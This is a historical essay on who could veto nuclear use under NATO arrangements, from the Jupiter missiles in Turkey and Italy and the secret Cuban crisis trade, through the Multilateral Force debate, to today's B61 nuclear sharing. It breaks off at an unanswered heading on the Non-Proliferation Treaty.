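Every NATO member approved the missile plan, but most declined to host the missiles (Seydi 2010, *Turkish–American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1957–63*). Some feared antagonising the Soviet Union, and others feared opposition at home. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, at first did not want to put missiles in Turkey because it bordered the Soviet Union, but refusals elsewhere, especially in France, left him with too few host countries.

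Turkey's leaders were eager to host the missiles. Criss (1997), in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, attributes this partly to fear of the Soviet Union and the prestige of modern weapons, and partly to dependence on American aid. The United States supplied $234 million of the $359 million that Turkey received from abroad in 1958. The Turkish government accepted the American draft agreement without changes, and the two governments concluded it in October 1959 by exchanging secret notes. Criss found no sign in the published minutes that parliament had discussed the agreement that month. Turkish newspapers wrote about "rockets" and rarely used the word "nuclear".

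### Missiles, warheads, crews and orders

Italy took two squadrons, with thirty missiles in total. Turkey took one squadron of fifteen missiles, with five launch positions, near the port of Izmir. American custodians held the warheads, and each host's air force was to take over the missiles once its crews were trained. The missiles were at the disposal of NATO's supreme commander in peace and war, but Seydi writes that the commander could launch those in Turkey only with the consent of the American and Turkish governments. This is a clearer right than the "joint decision" that Britain had over Thor. An Italian government paper of early 1963, summarised by the National Security Archive (2023), similarly described use of the missiles in Italy as "subject to the consensus of both Governments".

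The two keys were meant to enforce those terms. With slower weapons, the custodian could hold back part of the warhead, but the Pentagon thought this impractical for the Thor and Jupiter because refitting the part would take too long and might make the missile less safe. American control at launch therefore depended on the agreement between the governments and on the custodian's role in the firing. The US Department of Defense's own history says that custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

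It is less certain that Turkey had the other key in practice. Criss remarks in passing that Turkish personnel would not operate on a double-key basis, whereas the Pentagon's history describes two keys as the procedure for this class of missile. The dates may explain part of the disagreement. The first missiles in Turkey became operational in November 1961, but the Turkish Air Force took over its first launch position only on 19 October 1962, three days before Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. If each position had three missiles, Turkish crews were operating only three of the fifteen during the crisis. For the other twelve, the requirement for Turkey's consent apparently depended on the written agreement and on American willingness to honour it.

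Norstad's terms for Turkey also left out the intermediate national missile command that Italy was to have, unless Turkey later took a second squadron. An order to a Turkish crew would presumably have passed through fewer levels of national command than an order to an Italian crew.

Some American officials were glad to keep Turkey's role small. In February 1959 Norstad told Dulles that if people were worried about the Turks misusing the missiles, "we could drag out indefinitely" the arrangements that kept American personnel on the sites. But Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the missiles would give Turkey a lasting power to start a general war "in haste or error". He added that the United States could not easily take them back if an irresponsible government came to power. Owen's fear makes sense only if the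 American key might fail to stop a launch. Members of Congress soon came to share this fear because of what they saw on the sites.

### What the congressional visitors found

In November and December 1960 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee, led by Congressman Holifield, inspected American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe and became convinced that American custody was partly a fiction. Since July, allied aircraft and missiles on the highest alert had carried complete American weapons. Norstad had decided on this in January, and the allies he thought capable kept two aircraft in each squadron at fifteen minutes' notice. Pentagon officials had told Congress in 1958 that warheads would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles, and nobody told the committee about the change until it was in effect. The committee seriously doubted that the American guards' limited control over these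 weapons satisfied the law.

The committee also complained that the executive branch was making nuclear arrangements with allies before it had the agreements that Congress was entitled to review. At a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing in 1961, Holifield noted that the atomic cooperation agreement with Turkey dated from 1959 but the one with Italy only from early 1961. Italy already had Jupiters by then.

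The subcommittee wanted the sites better protected against rifle fire and saboteurs, and singled out a Jupiter site in Italy as vulnerable. It was at least as worried about the hosts. Allied troops protected the sites from outsiders, so a small American detachment was often all that could stop those troops from taking the warheads. The committee's staff told the State Department that the leaders of an army coup might seize an "inadequately protected" weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. They called this "a real threat in Turkey", where the army had overthrown the government in May 1960.

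The staff's evidence about Turkey was not strong. They claimed that Norstad had twice almost ordered the weapons out during the coup, and they cited a Turkish general who, at a cocktail party, had called for a preemptive war. Norstad replied to the first claim that his own staff had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date, and that he had not known about the check. But the staff who raised these claims did not need to show that a seizure was likely. The United States had promised Congress that an ally could not use these weapons without American agreement, and at some sites keeping that promise depended on a few guards.

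The subcommittee recommended replacing the Jupiters in Turkey with Polaris, a missile launched from American submarines. It also proposed a technical safeguard, the permissive action link, for weapons throughout NATO Europe. Holifield later told General Lyman Lemnitzer at a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy session that members had been interested in the device since 1960, when they asked two scientific consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into it.

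### How a code moved control to Washington

A permissive action link is a coded lock on the weapon itself. In principle, it interrupts the steps that arm the warhead until someone enters the right code, which a higher headquarters keeps away from the site. With such a lock on an allied missile, a launch would go roughly like this:

1. The president authorises the use of the weapon.
2. American headquarters send the code to the custodian through American channels.
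3. The custodian enters the code, and the warhead can then arm.
4. The American and allied officers carry out the launch as before.

With the lock, a custodian who panicked or was held at gunpoint could not supply the American half of the launch until the code arrived. An ally that stormed the site would capture a warhead it could not immediately use. It might try to bypass the lock or dismantle the warhead, but that would take time and skill, and the Americans would know the warhead was missing.

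Pentagon officials also considered less ambitious devices. In 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, compared a mechanical interlock with an electronic one. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reports that he thought a mechanical interlock could prevent unauthorised use but not premature use. An electronic one might prevent both, but was still years away.

Kennedy received the committee's report soon after he took office, when his advisers were already reviewing nuclear policy in Europe. In May 1961 he stopped sending additional warheads for allied forces. He let the shipments resume on 10 April 1962, but told the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon to make a "maximum effort" to develop the locks and install them in weapons deployed abroad. He also required his own approval for any further weapons for allied forces. Holifield and his senior colleagues heard about the resumption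 at a meeting on 1 May, recorded in *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). In June Kennedy issued another order, making the locks national policy for nuclear weapons in Europe.

The locks strengthened the American veto over allied use and moved it from the officer on the site to the president and his headquarters. The allies got no new veto. An Italian or Turkish officer could still refuse to turn his key, if he had one, but he could not put a code on an American missile. The new requirement also delayed the supply of nuclear weapons to Turkey, and the National Security Archive thinks this may have come up when American and Turkish officers met in 1963.

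### A promise to Moscow

Turkey had already persuaded Kennedy once to keep the Jupiters. In the spring of 1961 his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, suggested to Selim Sarper, the Turkish foreign minister, that the United States might withdraw them. Sarper objected that parliament had just approved Turkey's share of the costs, and that the Polaris submarines would not reach the Mediterranean until 1963. Norstad wanted the missiles too. After Khrushchev took a hard line with Kennedy at their Vienna summit in June, American officials also feared that cancelling the missiles would look weak. Kennedy went ahead with them, although the Joint Committee had called them obsolete and likely to be destroyed in a first attack.

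The Turkish objection carried much less weight during the Cuban crisis. Notes by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, show that he was considering trading the Jupiters for the Soviet missiles in Cuba by 18 October 1962, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Khrushchev then publicly proposed a trade, and Turkey publicly rejected it. Criss reports that Kennedy told his advisers the United States could not suggest removing the missiles, but Turkey was free to offer.

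Nobody persuaded the Turks to offer the missiles' removal. On 27 October Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but that the promise had to stay secret. On the same day, according to Seydi, the president instructed his ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, to assure the Turkish government that the United States would make no bargain without its agreement. Two days later Turkey thanked him for refusing to make a deal.

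The secret promise covered the fifteen missiles in Turkey and did not mention Italy. But removing only the Turkish missiles would have made the deal easier to guess, so the thirty in Italy had to be removed as well.

### Modernisation

Washington told both hosts that it was modernising NATO's nuclear forces. Polaris submarines would patrol the Mediterranean in place of the Jupiters, which were slow to launch and easy to hit. This explanation was true but incomplete, and it was a good argument for the change. But Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, also told the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, that the United States had refused to discuss with the Soviet Union whether the Jupiters were comparable to the missiles in Cuba. McNamara misled his own side too. He put a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why.

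According to the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the American embassy that Italians suspected a deal behind the missiles' withdrawal. The Italian defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, called the withdrawal a "graphic step backward" for Italy's part in nuclear deterrence. Sancar said the central problem was Turkey's confidence in the United States.

NATO as a whole had even less influence. Nash (1997) writes in *The Other Missiles of October* that NATO's council technically had to approve the removal, but its members first learned about the Italian missiles from the press. American officials preferred the word "endorsement" to avoid a divisive debate in the council. When the council met in February 1963, it decided there was nothing left to approve.

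Italy and Turkey tried to keep some control over Polaris, the Jupiters' replacement. The Italian paper of early 1963 proposed a pilot force on submarines, with mixed crews and the same requirement that both governments agree. Feridun Erkin, who had succeeded Sarper, asked for "bilateral control" of Polaris, which he thought should mean mixed crews. The Americans refused. Turkish and Italian officers could help choose Polaris targets at NATO headquarters, but the submarines had American crews and needed no foreign key. Replacing the Jupiters therefore ended the two hosts' veto.

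A Turkish officer could have stopped a launch by refusing to turn his key, but the key gave Turkey no power to stop the Americans from withdrawing the missiles or bargaining them away to an adversary. A partner state that wanted a say in those decisions would have needed a separate right to one, and would have had to know that the owner was negotiating.

### Was the withdrawal simply imposed?

The hosts did have some power, though, and Turkey bargained fairly hard. Erkin told Hare that the Turkish military had the "final word". American officials feared that the generals would delay the dismantling or the parliamentary approval, and Washington had promised Moscow a date. That promise gave Turkey leverage that did not depend on a launch key, even though the Turks did not know about it.

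The United States made concessions to Turkey to avoid a delay in removing the missiles. It brought forward the delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, which Nash says delayed Taiwan's deliveries by six months. It had also planned to cut Turkish military aid to $120 million. In March 1963, while General Robert Wood was travelling to talks with the Turkish general staff, the State Department authorised him to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million, without mentioning any sums. He also accepted a Turkish request for a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir, over the US Navy's objections. A State Department official who went with him reported that there would be "no stalling". Italy's prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, had agreed more easily, in January, and Italy received Sergeant missiles to replace its older Corporals.

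Turkish ministers also helped to shape how the removal was announced. In December 1962 Erkin suggested that Washington or NATO first announce a general review of weapons, so that the Turkish public would accept the removal more easily. He later asked that the announcement not describe the plan as an American proposal that Turkey had accepted, because that might suggest a link with Cuba.

The dismantling began in Italy on 1 April 1963 and in Turkey on 15 April, the day after the submarine *Sam Houston* arrived at Izmir. The last Jupiter in Turkey was taken down on 24 April. Nash thinks the hosts gained a good deal. They got weapons they might not otherwise have had, each freed more than two thousand skilled technicians for other work, and both lost missiles likely to attract a Soviet attack. But he concludes that the United States went behind the backs of allies who depended on it and traded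 part of their security for its own.

Nash is right on both points, and the benefits do not make up for the lack of consent. Turkey agreed to the withdrawal based on a false account. Had it known the truth, it might have asked for more, or refused and put Kennedy in serious difficulty with Moscow. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been prime minister during the crisis, told the Turkish parliament that the Americans had described the missiles as outdated, but "we later learned that they had made a deal with the USSR". He concluded that Turkey should not let the Americans drag it into an unwanted crisis. Seydi finds this rather emotional, since successive Turkish governments had insisted on keeping missiles they had good reason to know were obsolete.

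## Why did the plan for a jointly owned NATO missile fleet fail?

While the United States refused Turkey and Italy a share in control of its Polaris submarines, it offered its allies a share in a different Polaris force, the Multilateral Force. This would have been a fleet of surface ships that several NATO countries owned, paid for and manned together. Under the first American plan, the participants could fire its missiles only by unanimous vote, so each would have had a veto. The allies argued about the fleet for several years and never built it.

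### Ships, missiles and crews

In December 1960 Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, offered NATO five American submarines with eighty Polaris missiles if the Europeans could agree on how to manage them. Kustnetsov (2004), in *The Multilateral Force debates*, describes the worries behind the offer. After Sputnik, Europeans doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them, and some analysts feared that West Germany would follow Britain and France in building its own bomb. The force would have had little military purpose, since the United States would still have held 95 percent of NATO's nuclear weapons.

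Early in 1963 Kennedy replaced the submarines with surface ships and sent an ambassador, Livingston Merchant, to present the plan in Europe. It called for 25 ships with eight missiles each, according to The Press's *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"* (1965). The Press's *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) describes a separate proposal under which Britain and the United States would also assign bombers and submarines to NATO, but each could withdraw them if it thought its supreme national interests required this. A jointly owned ship with a mixed crew would have been harder for any one country to withdraw.

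Many people doubted that a crew from several countries could work. Time reported that Field Marshal Montgomery told the House of Lords, "You might as well man a ship with a party of politicians." The US Navy tried it for 18 months from June 1964 on a destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*. Ten American officers and 164 American sailors made up about half the crew, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The captain and his deputy were American, and everyone used English (The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*). *In Common Cause* (2005), a history of the trial, calls it a considerable success but describes inherent long-term disadvantages in manning a ship this way. The trial showed that sailors from seven countries could run a warship together, but it could not show whether their governments would agree to fire a nuclear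 missile.

### Who would decide to fire?

Kennedy's instructions to Merchant proposed a committee that would fire the missiles only by unanimous vote. In a March 1963 note, Gerard Smith, an American official working on the plan, suggested that the members settle production, deployment and targeting by less than unanimity. He added that they might reconsider the unanimity rule for firing as they gained experience (Smith, 1963, *Dictabelt from Mr Smith*). The governments never agreed on a voting formula.

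The allies also disagreed about who should sit on the committee. In January 1964 Italy objected to a British idea that only countries with nuclear weapons should take part in the decision, and wanted seats to depend on financial contributions. Turkey and the Netherlands also disliked the British idea, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note by Head of MD Cabinet on 10th Meeting of MLF Group* (1964).

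The most important question was whether the United States would keep its veto permanently. If it did, the allies would be paying for missiles whose launch they could block but not order on their own. If it gave up the veto, countries without nuclear weapons would gain a share in a force that could start a nuclear war against American wishes.

American and British ministers argued about the fleet in Washington on 7 December 1964, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964). McNamara said he had told the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, "quite categorically" that the United States could not join a force in which it had no veto. He had also told von Hassel that the fleet would replace American weapons rather than add to them, so Germany would be paying for something the United States had financed until then.

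Von Hassel still wanted the fleet. He told McNamara that his government feared its own people, some of whom would demand more if Germany had no part in the force. He also worried that the United States might turn isolationist, and thought the fleet would tie it to Europe. Smith had made a similar argument for keeping the American veto in 1963. He thought that if the Americans gave it up, pressure would grow to push them out of Europe.

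The British defence secretary, Denis Healey, believed that other Germans saw the fleet as a step towards a European force without an American veto. Von Hassel may have shared that hope. *Germany and MLF*, a March 1964 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, said he talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up their special veto once the force existed. He could have accepted the veto to get the fleet started while still hoping to negotiate it away later, which worried the British.

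The Americans would not rule out giving up their veto, but George Ball, the under secretary of state, said they could consider it only if Europe united under a single executive. He did not want to say "never", because that would help the Europeans who agreed with the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that Europe should depend less on Washington. Patrick Gordon Walker, the British foreign secretary, replied that leaving the possibility open would "raise hopes that should not have been" raised.

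Ball pointed out that Britain would have its own veto in any case. This did not reassure Gordon Walker, who thought one nation could hold out against the others only up to a point. He was right to distinguish between having a veto and being able to use it, because a government that refuses alone in a crisis, while its allies demand an answer, may soon give in.

### Do more vetoes mean less deterrence?

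If many governments can each veto a launch, an enemy may conclude that it will never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each government would consent to fire with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* governments consent is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.81 for two governments and about 0.21 for fifteen, the number of NATO members at the time.

Majority voting would remove most of the problem. With the same numbers, at least eight of the fifteen would almost always consent. If the United States kept a veto and the other fourteen decided by majority, the chance of a launch would be about 0.9. The American veto alone would therefore have reduced the force's credibility only a little, and most of the damage comes from giving the other fourteen vetoes as well.

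In *NATO Nuclear Use Decision-Making During the Cold War*, Jeffrey Michaels describes how NATO governments tried to consult the non-nuclear members without giving them a veto that would undermine deterrence. They deliberately kept the procedure vague, although this would almost certainly have caused trouble in a war.

However, the figure of 0.21 depends on the governments deciding independently, which they would not do. They would see the same attack, share intelligence and put pressure on one another. Suppose instead that four crises in five are so clear that every government consents, and that in the fifth each government is as likely to refuse as to consent. Each still consents with probability 0.9 overall, but the chance that they all do is very different:

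| Governments with a veto | Independent decisions | Mostly shared decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

In the second case, adding thirteen vetoes to the first two makes little difference, because nobody would use a veto in a clear crisis and one of the first two holders would probably refuse in a doubtful one anyway.

An attack would also change how willing governments were to fire. A government whose cities had just been bombed might consent to a launch it would have refused the day before, but an attack on one ally could make another more cautious if it still hoped to stay out of the war. West Germany would probably have been the first battlefield, and it worried that other Europeans would veto the use of nuclear weapons on its territory. According to a paper on the fleet, filed with Hoag's *The Evolution of NATO Strategy*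 (1963), governments would have longer to consult if they held the fleet back for a second wave of attack, but the ships would then have to survive the first.

Finally, a deadlock over the fleet would not have disarmed NATO. The president could still have fired the much larger American force without any ally's consent, and the Soviet Union knew it. This is the best reply to the argument about deterrence, but it also weakens the case for building the fleet, because if NATO could deter an attack even with the fleet deadlocked, it had little military need for it. As with Thor, the allies' vetoes would have covered too few missiles to restrain the United States much.

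### Britain's rival plan

Both Conservative and Labour governments in Britain disliked the fleet. The Conservatives thought it was an expensive answer to a German threat that did not exist, and in June 1964 they proposed mixed crews for land-based weapons instead (Hansard (1964)). Labour won the election that October and proposed a larger Atlantic Nuclear Force.

Under Britain's 1964 proposal for an Atlantic Nuclear Force (*Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal*, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Britain would contribute eight squadrons of V-bombers (64 aircraft) and replace them with Polaris submarines between 1968 and 1970. The United States would provide at least as many submarines as Britain, for a combined six or eight carrying 96 or 128 missiles. France could add forces if it wished, and the countries without nuclear weapons would take part in a jointly owned element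 with crews of mixed nationality.

The United States and Britain, and France if it joined, would each have a veto over the whole force. So would any country in the mixed element that wanted one. NATO members outside the force would have none, because the British thought a possible veto by non-participants would make the deterrent less credible, though they did not apply the same reasoning to participants.

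The plan would have let another participant veto the use of Britain's own submarines, not just a new fleet. Britain would have committed the submarines for as long as NATO existed. No other proposal of the period gave non-nuclear allies so much say over a nuclear state's own main force. Gordon Walker called it a great concession and told the Americans that control, rather than mixed crews, made countries equal. However, Britain would have kept some V-bombers for duties outside the NATO area.

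The British objected to the surface fleet itself, arguing that NATO already had enough strategic weapons and could use the ships only in an all-out war in which it was using everything else as well. They also argued that more missiles might harm relations with the Soviet Union, and that the ships would cost money, need sailors and risk incidents at sea. Britain preferred to put mixed crews on existing Minuteman missiles in the United States. McNamara thought this dangerous. He also wanted to hide a redesign of the missile from the Soviet Union, and foreign crew members would make that hard. Ball added that the Germans wanted something in Europe, not missiles that the United States physically controlled.

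The two governments also disagreed about a future European force. The British wanted the charter to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons to any non-nuclear country or group of such countries. Healey feared that the American promise to reconsider the veto for a united Europe could end efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not see the problem because he could not imagine a united Europe without France or Britain, which already had nuclear weapons.

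### Opposition from Paris and Moscow

In January 1963 de Gaulle refused to join the fleet and instead offered Germany a part in the French nuclear force. But he did not at first try to keep Germany out of the fleet, and that March a French diplomat assured Smith that France would not block it. According to Kustnetsov, France tolerated the plan until late October 1964, when an agreement looked close. France then said it would regard German participation as an unfriendly act, and threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market.

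Germany's chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, was in a weak position. France was also demanding that he agree by mid-December to lower grain prices, which would hurt German farmers before an election. His party was divided too. The former defence minister Franz Josef Strauss opposed the fleet because he wanted a strong Europe built around France and Germany. France had no vote in the fleet and no veto over it, but it could make joining very politically damaging for Germany, the country that wanted the fleet most.

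The Soviet Union called the fleet a way to satisfy German nuclear ambitions and proposed a non-proliferation treaty that would deny West Germany any access to nuclear weapons. Such a treaty gained supporters in London and Washington after China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1965 Senator Robert Kennedy suggested changing the plans for the fleet to meet Soviet objections. According to a White House memorandum in the LBJ Library (2025), none of the administration's own papers on the subject had suggested such a change.

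Congress would have had to approve a treaty, and some of its members already thought that American custody of the weapons in Europe was partly a fiction. Smith considered offering Congress a package in which the Europeans would promise not to make nuclear weapons while they belonged to the fleet, and Congress would repeal the 1958 legislation that had allowed the United States to give allies more nuclear help. He also hoped that officials would remind sceptics in Congress that Eisenhower had approved of mixed crews. Congress never had to decide, because the governments did not agree on a treaty.

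### After December 1964

Johnson dropped the deadline for an agreement shortly before the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, arrived in December 1964. On 17 December, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), he ordered officials not to press for a binding agreement. Any charter would have to require American consent before the missiles could be fired. The members could reconsider the charter if Europe achieved full political unity, but any change would need a unanimous vote, so the United States could have blocked the removal of its veto.

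Johnson's other conditions made an agreement unlikely. The United States would not reach an agreement with Britain without considering German interests, or with Germany without considering those of other Europeans. It would sign nothing until it had carefully explored what France wanted, and nothing that shut France out. Each condition was reasonable, but together they let reluctant governments delay the plan indefinitely. Johnson also saw no American need to reach even an agreement in principle within three months.

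Kustnetsov attributes Johnson's retreat to French opposition, British reluctance and the mixed feelings of other allies. Germany had accepted the American veto in April 1963, so the veto alone was not enough to defeat the plan. But it left the other allies with little reason to pay for the fleet, and uncertainty about how long the veto would last gave Britain a reason to stay out.

The allies approved neither the American nor the British plan in 1965. That December, Erhard asked again for a "hardware" solution, meaning a share in actual weapons. But in the spring of 1966 Johnson told his planners to assume that any NATO nuclear force would include no surface fleet or submarines with mixed crews, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)*.

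By then McNamara had offered the allies a part in planning instead, through a committee of defence ministers that would discuss how NATO might use nuclear weapons. The committee first met in November 1965 and led to the Nuclear Planning Group, a permanent forum for consultation that NATO set up in December 1966. The Office of the Historian notes that Germany remained especially concerned about prior consultation, and that Johnson approved separate arrangements for it in March 1968. When the allies gave up their claim to own part of a nuclear force, they also gave up the veto that came with ownership.

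## Who can say no in NATO nuclear sharing today?

Nuclear sharing, which is older than the Nuclear Planning Group, gives some NATO members a part in carrying out a nuclear attack. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at bases in allied countries, and several of those countries train their own pilots to drop them. A host state can refuse to provide its pilots or airfields, but it cannot stop the United States from using another weapon from somewhere else.

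### Bombs, bases and aircraft

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the United States had 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs in Europe in January 2026. The B61-12 is a bomb for aircraft, with a guided tail that makes it more accurate than the versions it replaced. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, estimate how many are at each base:

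| Base | Host state | Bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, flown in for the purpose |

On these figures, allied pilots would carry about half of the bombs and American pilots the rest. Greek and Turkish F-16s also have a nuclear role, but only as a contingency, and the United States has removed the bombs from the two countries' national bases.

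Britain may already be a sixth host. There are signs that the United States recently shipped bombs to Lakenheath, an American air base in eastern England, although construction there was unfinished. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) leaves the question open. Its figures for 2026 are six or seven bases in five or six countries.

Britain also plans to fly the mission itself. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35As, which can carry the B61-12, and base them at Marham. The base has 24 underground storage vaults dating from the late 1990s. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the government did not say where the bombs would be stored or whether the United States would send more of them to Europe.

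In 2026 it became less clear which aircraft Britain would use for the nuclear mission it has promised to join. Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck, who directs the RAF's equipment programmes, said that the RAF had bought the 12 F-35As for its conversion units, which train pilots, and that the nuclear commitment was separate (UK Defence Journal's *New F-35As not bought for nuclear role says Beck*). Ministers had hoped for the first deliveries before the end of the decade, but *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) puts them in the early 2030s.

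### What the consultation rules promise

The rules on consultation come from a compromise made in Athens in 1962. Other allies wanted the same assurance that Britain had sought in the early 1950s, and the Americans still wanted to stay free to act. The United States would try to consult its allies before releasing nuclear weapons "if time permitted", and the allies acknowledged that in a crisis the chances of this would probably be "extremely limited" (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, 2023).

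The Nuclear Planning Group first met in Washington in April 1967. Only seven countries sat on it at a time, according to NATO's history of the group. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and the other members took one-year turns in the remaining three. All NATO members except France now belong.

By 1975 the allies had a fuller procedure, according to a Congressional Research Service report from that year. A request to use nuclear weapons would go to NATO's council or its defence committee, where every member could give its view. The allies would give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected: those supplying the warheads and the delivery vehicles, and the one from whose territory the weapons would be used.

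A host whose own aircraft carried the bombs would qualify twice, because it supplied both the aircraft and the territory. But the United States would always qualify because it supplied the warheads, so the rule helped a host most against the other allies and least in a disagreement with Washington. The rule gave weight to opinions but did not require anyone's consent. The president could have overridden an objection from either West Germany or Norway, although West Germany's would have counted for more.

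### From request to take-off

Much of the current procedure is secret. Each host has an agreement with the United States on storing, guarding and releasing the bombs, and the two air forces have a more detailed technical agreement, of which the public knows little beyond a code name. (Germany's is Toolchest, and Italy's is Stone Ax.) A mission by allied aircraft would probably go roughly as follows:

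1. A military commander or a government proposes a nuclear strike, and the proposal goes to the allies. No ally can stop another from proposing one.
2. The Nuclear Planning Group discusses it. A NATO factsheet of 2022 requires the group's "explicit political approval". NATO takes its decisions by consensus, so on paper any of the group's 31 members could block the mission.
3. The American president and the British prime minister give their authorisation. The factsheet names both, so either could apparently stop the mission by refusing.
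4. The Americans send the code that unlocks the bombs. The American squadron guarding them then hands them to the host's air force. The president can still stop the mission by withholding the code.
5. The host government orders its pilots to take off. It can keep its own aircraft on the ground by not giving the order.
6. Other allies send escorts, tankers and other support. They can make the mission harder by staying at home, but they probably can't stop it.

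The American veto is by far the firmest because it has a physical basis. Modern locks on the bombs require a six- or twelve-digit code and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The host country's veto also has a physical basis, because only the host can order its pilots to fly.

Kristensen and colleagues do not see why a British prime minister should have to authorise the release of American bombs. The factsheet's sentence may cover two kinds of weapon, because Britain has assigned its own nuclear forces to NATO since 1962 and only the prime minister can release them. However, Fortune's *The UK is buying F-35 fighter jets capable of carrying nuclear weapons* (2025) reports that a British mission with American bombs would need the approval of the Nuclear Planning Group, the president and the prime minister. On such a mission, the prime minister would have a veto as head of the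 government that owned the aircraft, whatever the factsheet meant.

The group's approval is the least certain of these vetoes. Maria Eagle, then the British minister for defence procurement, told the Commons in June 2025 that any deployment under the mission "requires the agreement" of the 31 allies (Hansard's *Nuclear-certified Aircraft Procurement* (2025)). That applies to a NATO mission, but the United States could also act on its own. NATO's current account of its nuclear policy describes this as an advantage, because an enemy must reckon with the decisions of the United States, Britain and France as well as NATO's. If one ally blocked a strike in the group, the president could order a national one with American aircraft.

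The group might also be too slow. Kristensen and colleagues find it hard to imagine all the allies agreeing to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy had already used them against a member. They find it equally hard to imagine that there would be time for high-level consultation once a full nuclear exchange had begun. In 1989 the Australian expert Des Ball thought it difficult to imagine a system less able than NATO's to respond in time. That was decades ago, and in November 2024 NATO put an initial $500 million into modernising its systems for nuclear command, control and consultation. Better communications would help governments consult quickly, but would do less to help 31 of them agree.

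### Refusing to fly

Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands can each refuse to fly, and Britain will be able to once it has joined. When an MP asked Eagle whether the British aircraft would be under a dual key, she did not answer directly but said that Britain "will always retain the right to decide whether or not to participate". Another MP then urged the government to be open about the decision being an American one, and she did not contradict him. The Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (March 2026) confirmed that the United States keeps control and custody of the bombs. The arrangement for British aircraft therefore works like a dual key.

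Britain would also depend on other allies to refuel its F-35As in the air. An MP pointed out that the RAF's tankers use a method that does not suit the F-35A, and Eagle replied that NATO would provide the refuelling. On a long mission, an ally with suitable tankers might therefore be able to keep British aircraft from reaching their targets by refusing to refuel them.

Pilots might also refuse. In 2008 the German defence ministry's legal guidelines for soldiers prohibited them from taking part in the use of nuclear weapons, even though German crews were training to use them. The revised guidelines of 2018 reportedly omit the prohibition. While the prohibition lasted, a German pilot could have cited his own ministry's instructions as a reason to disobey.

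If a host country refuses to fly, the United States could still use the bombs. American F-15Es, F-16s, F-35As and B-2 bombers can also carry the B61-12, so the United States could send its own aircraft to collect the bombs or move them elsewhere. It would need the host's airfield to do this, so a refusal to fly is much stronger if the host also bars the United States from using its territory.

### Refusing the territory

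A host can control its territory without expelling the bombs, as Turkey does. It lets the United States store 20 to 30 of them at Incirlik but not base fighter-bombers there permanently. In a crisis, the United States would have to fly aircraft in to collect the bombs or ship the bombs to another base. Turkey would get some notice and a chance to close the airfield before the aircraft arrived. Italy has no such protection at Aviano, where two squadrons of American F-16s share the base with the bombs. If the US president ordered those aircraft to take off, Italy would depend on the United States to respect its refusal, as Britain and Spain did over their bases in 2026.

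A quarrel with a host can also put the bombs at risk. Congress stopped military aid to Turkey in February 1975 because Turkey had used American weapons to invade Cyprus. Turkey then began to close American bases. Documents published by the National Security Archive show President Ford discussing the nuclear weapons in Turkey with Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown said that the Turks had behaved responsibly, although "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites. To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then get the weapons out.

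Schlesinger evidently thought the United States would need Turkey to cooperate, or at least not interfere, to remove its own weapons. A host country could probably keep the bombs inside a base by surrounding it with troops, but that would be a hostile act against an ally.

As with Thor, a host's refusal leaves the rest of the American arsenal available. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads on its long-range missiles and at its bomber bases, and about 3,700 warheads in its whole military stockpile. Italy hosts more of the bombs than any other country. If it grounded its Tornados and closed both bases, 30 to 45 bombs would be out of immediate use, but the missile submarines and the bombers in the United States would be unaffected.

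### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

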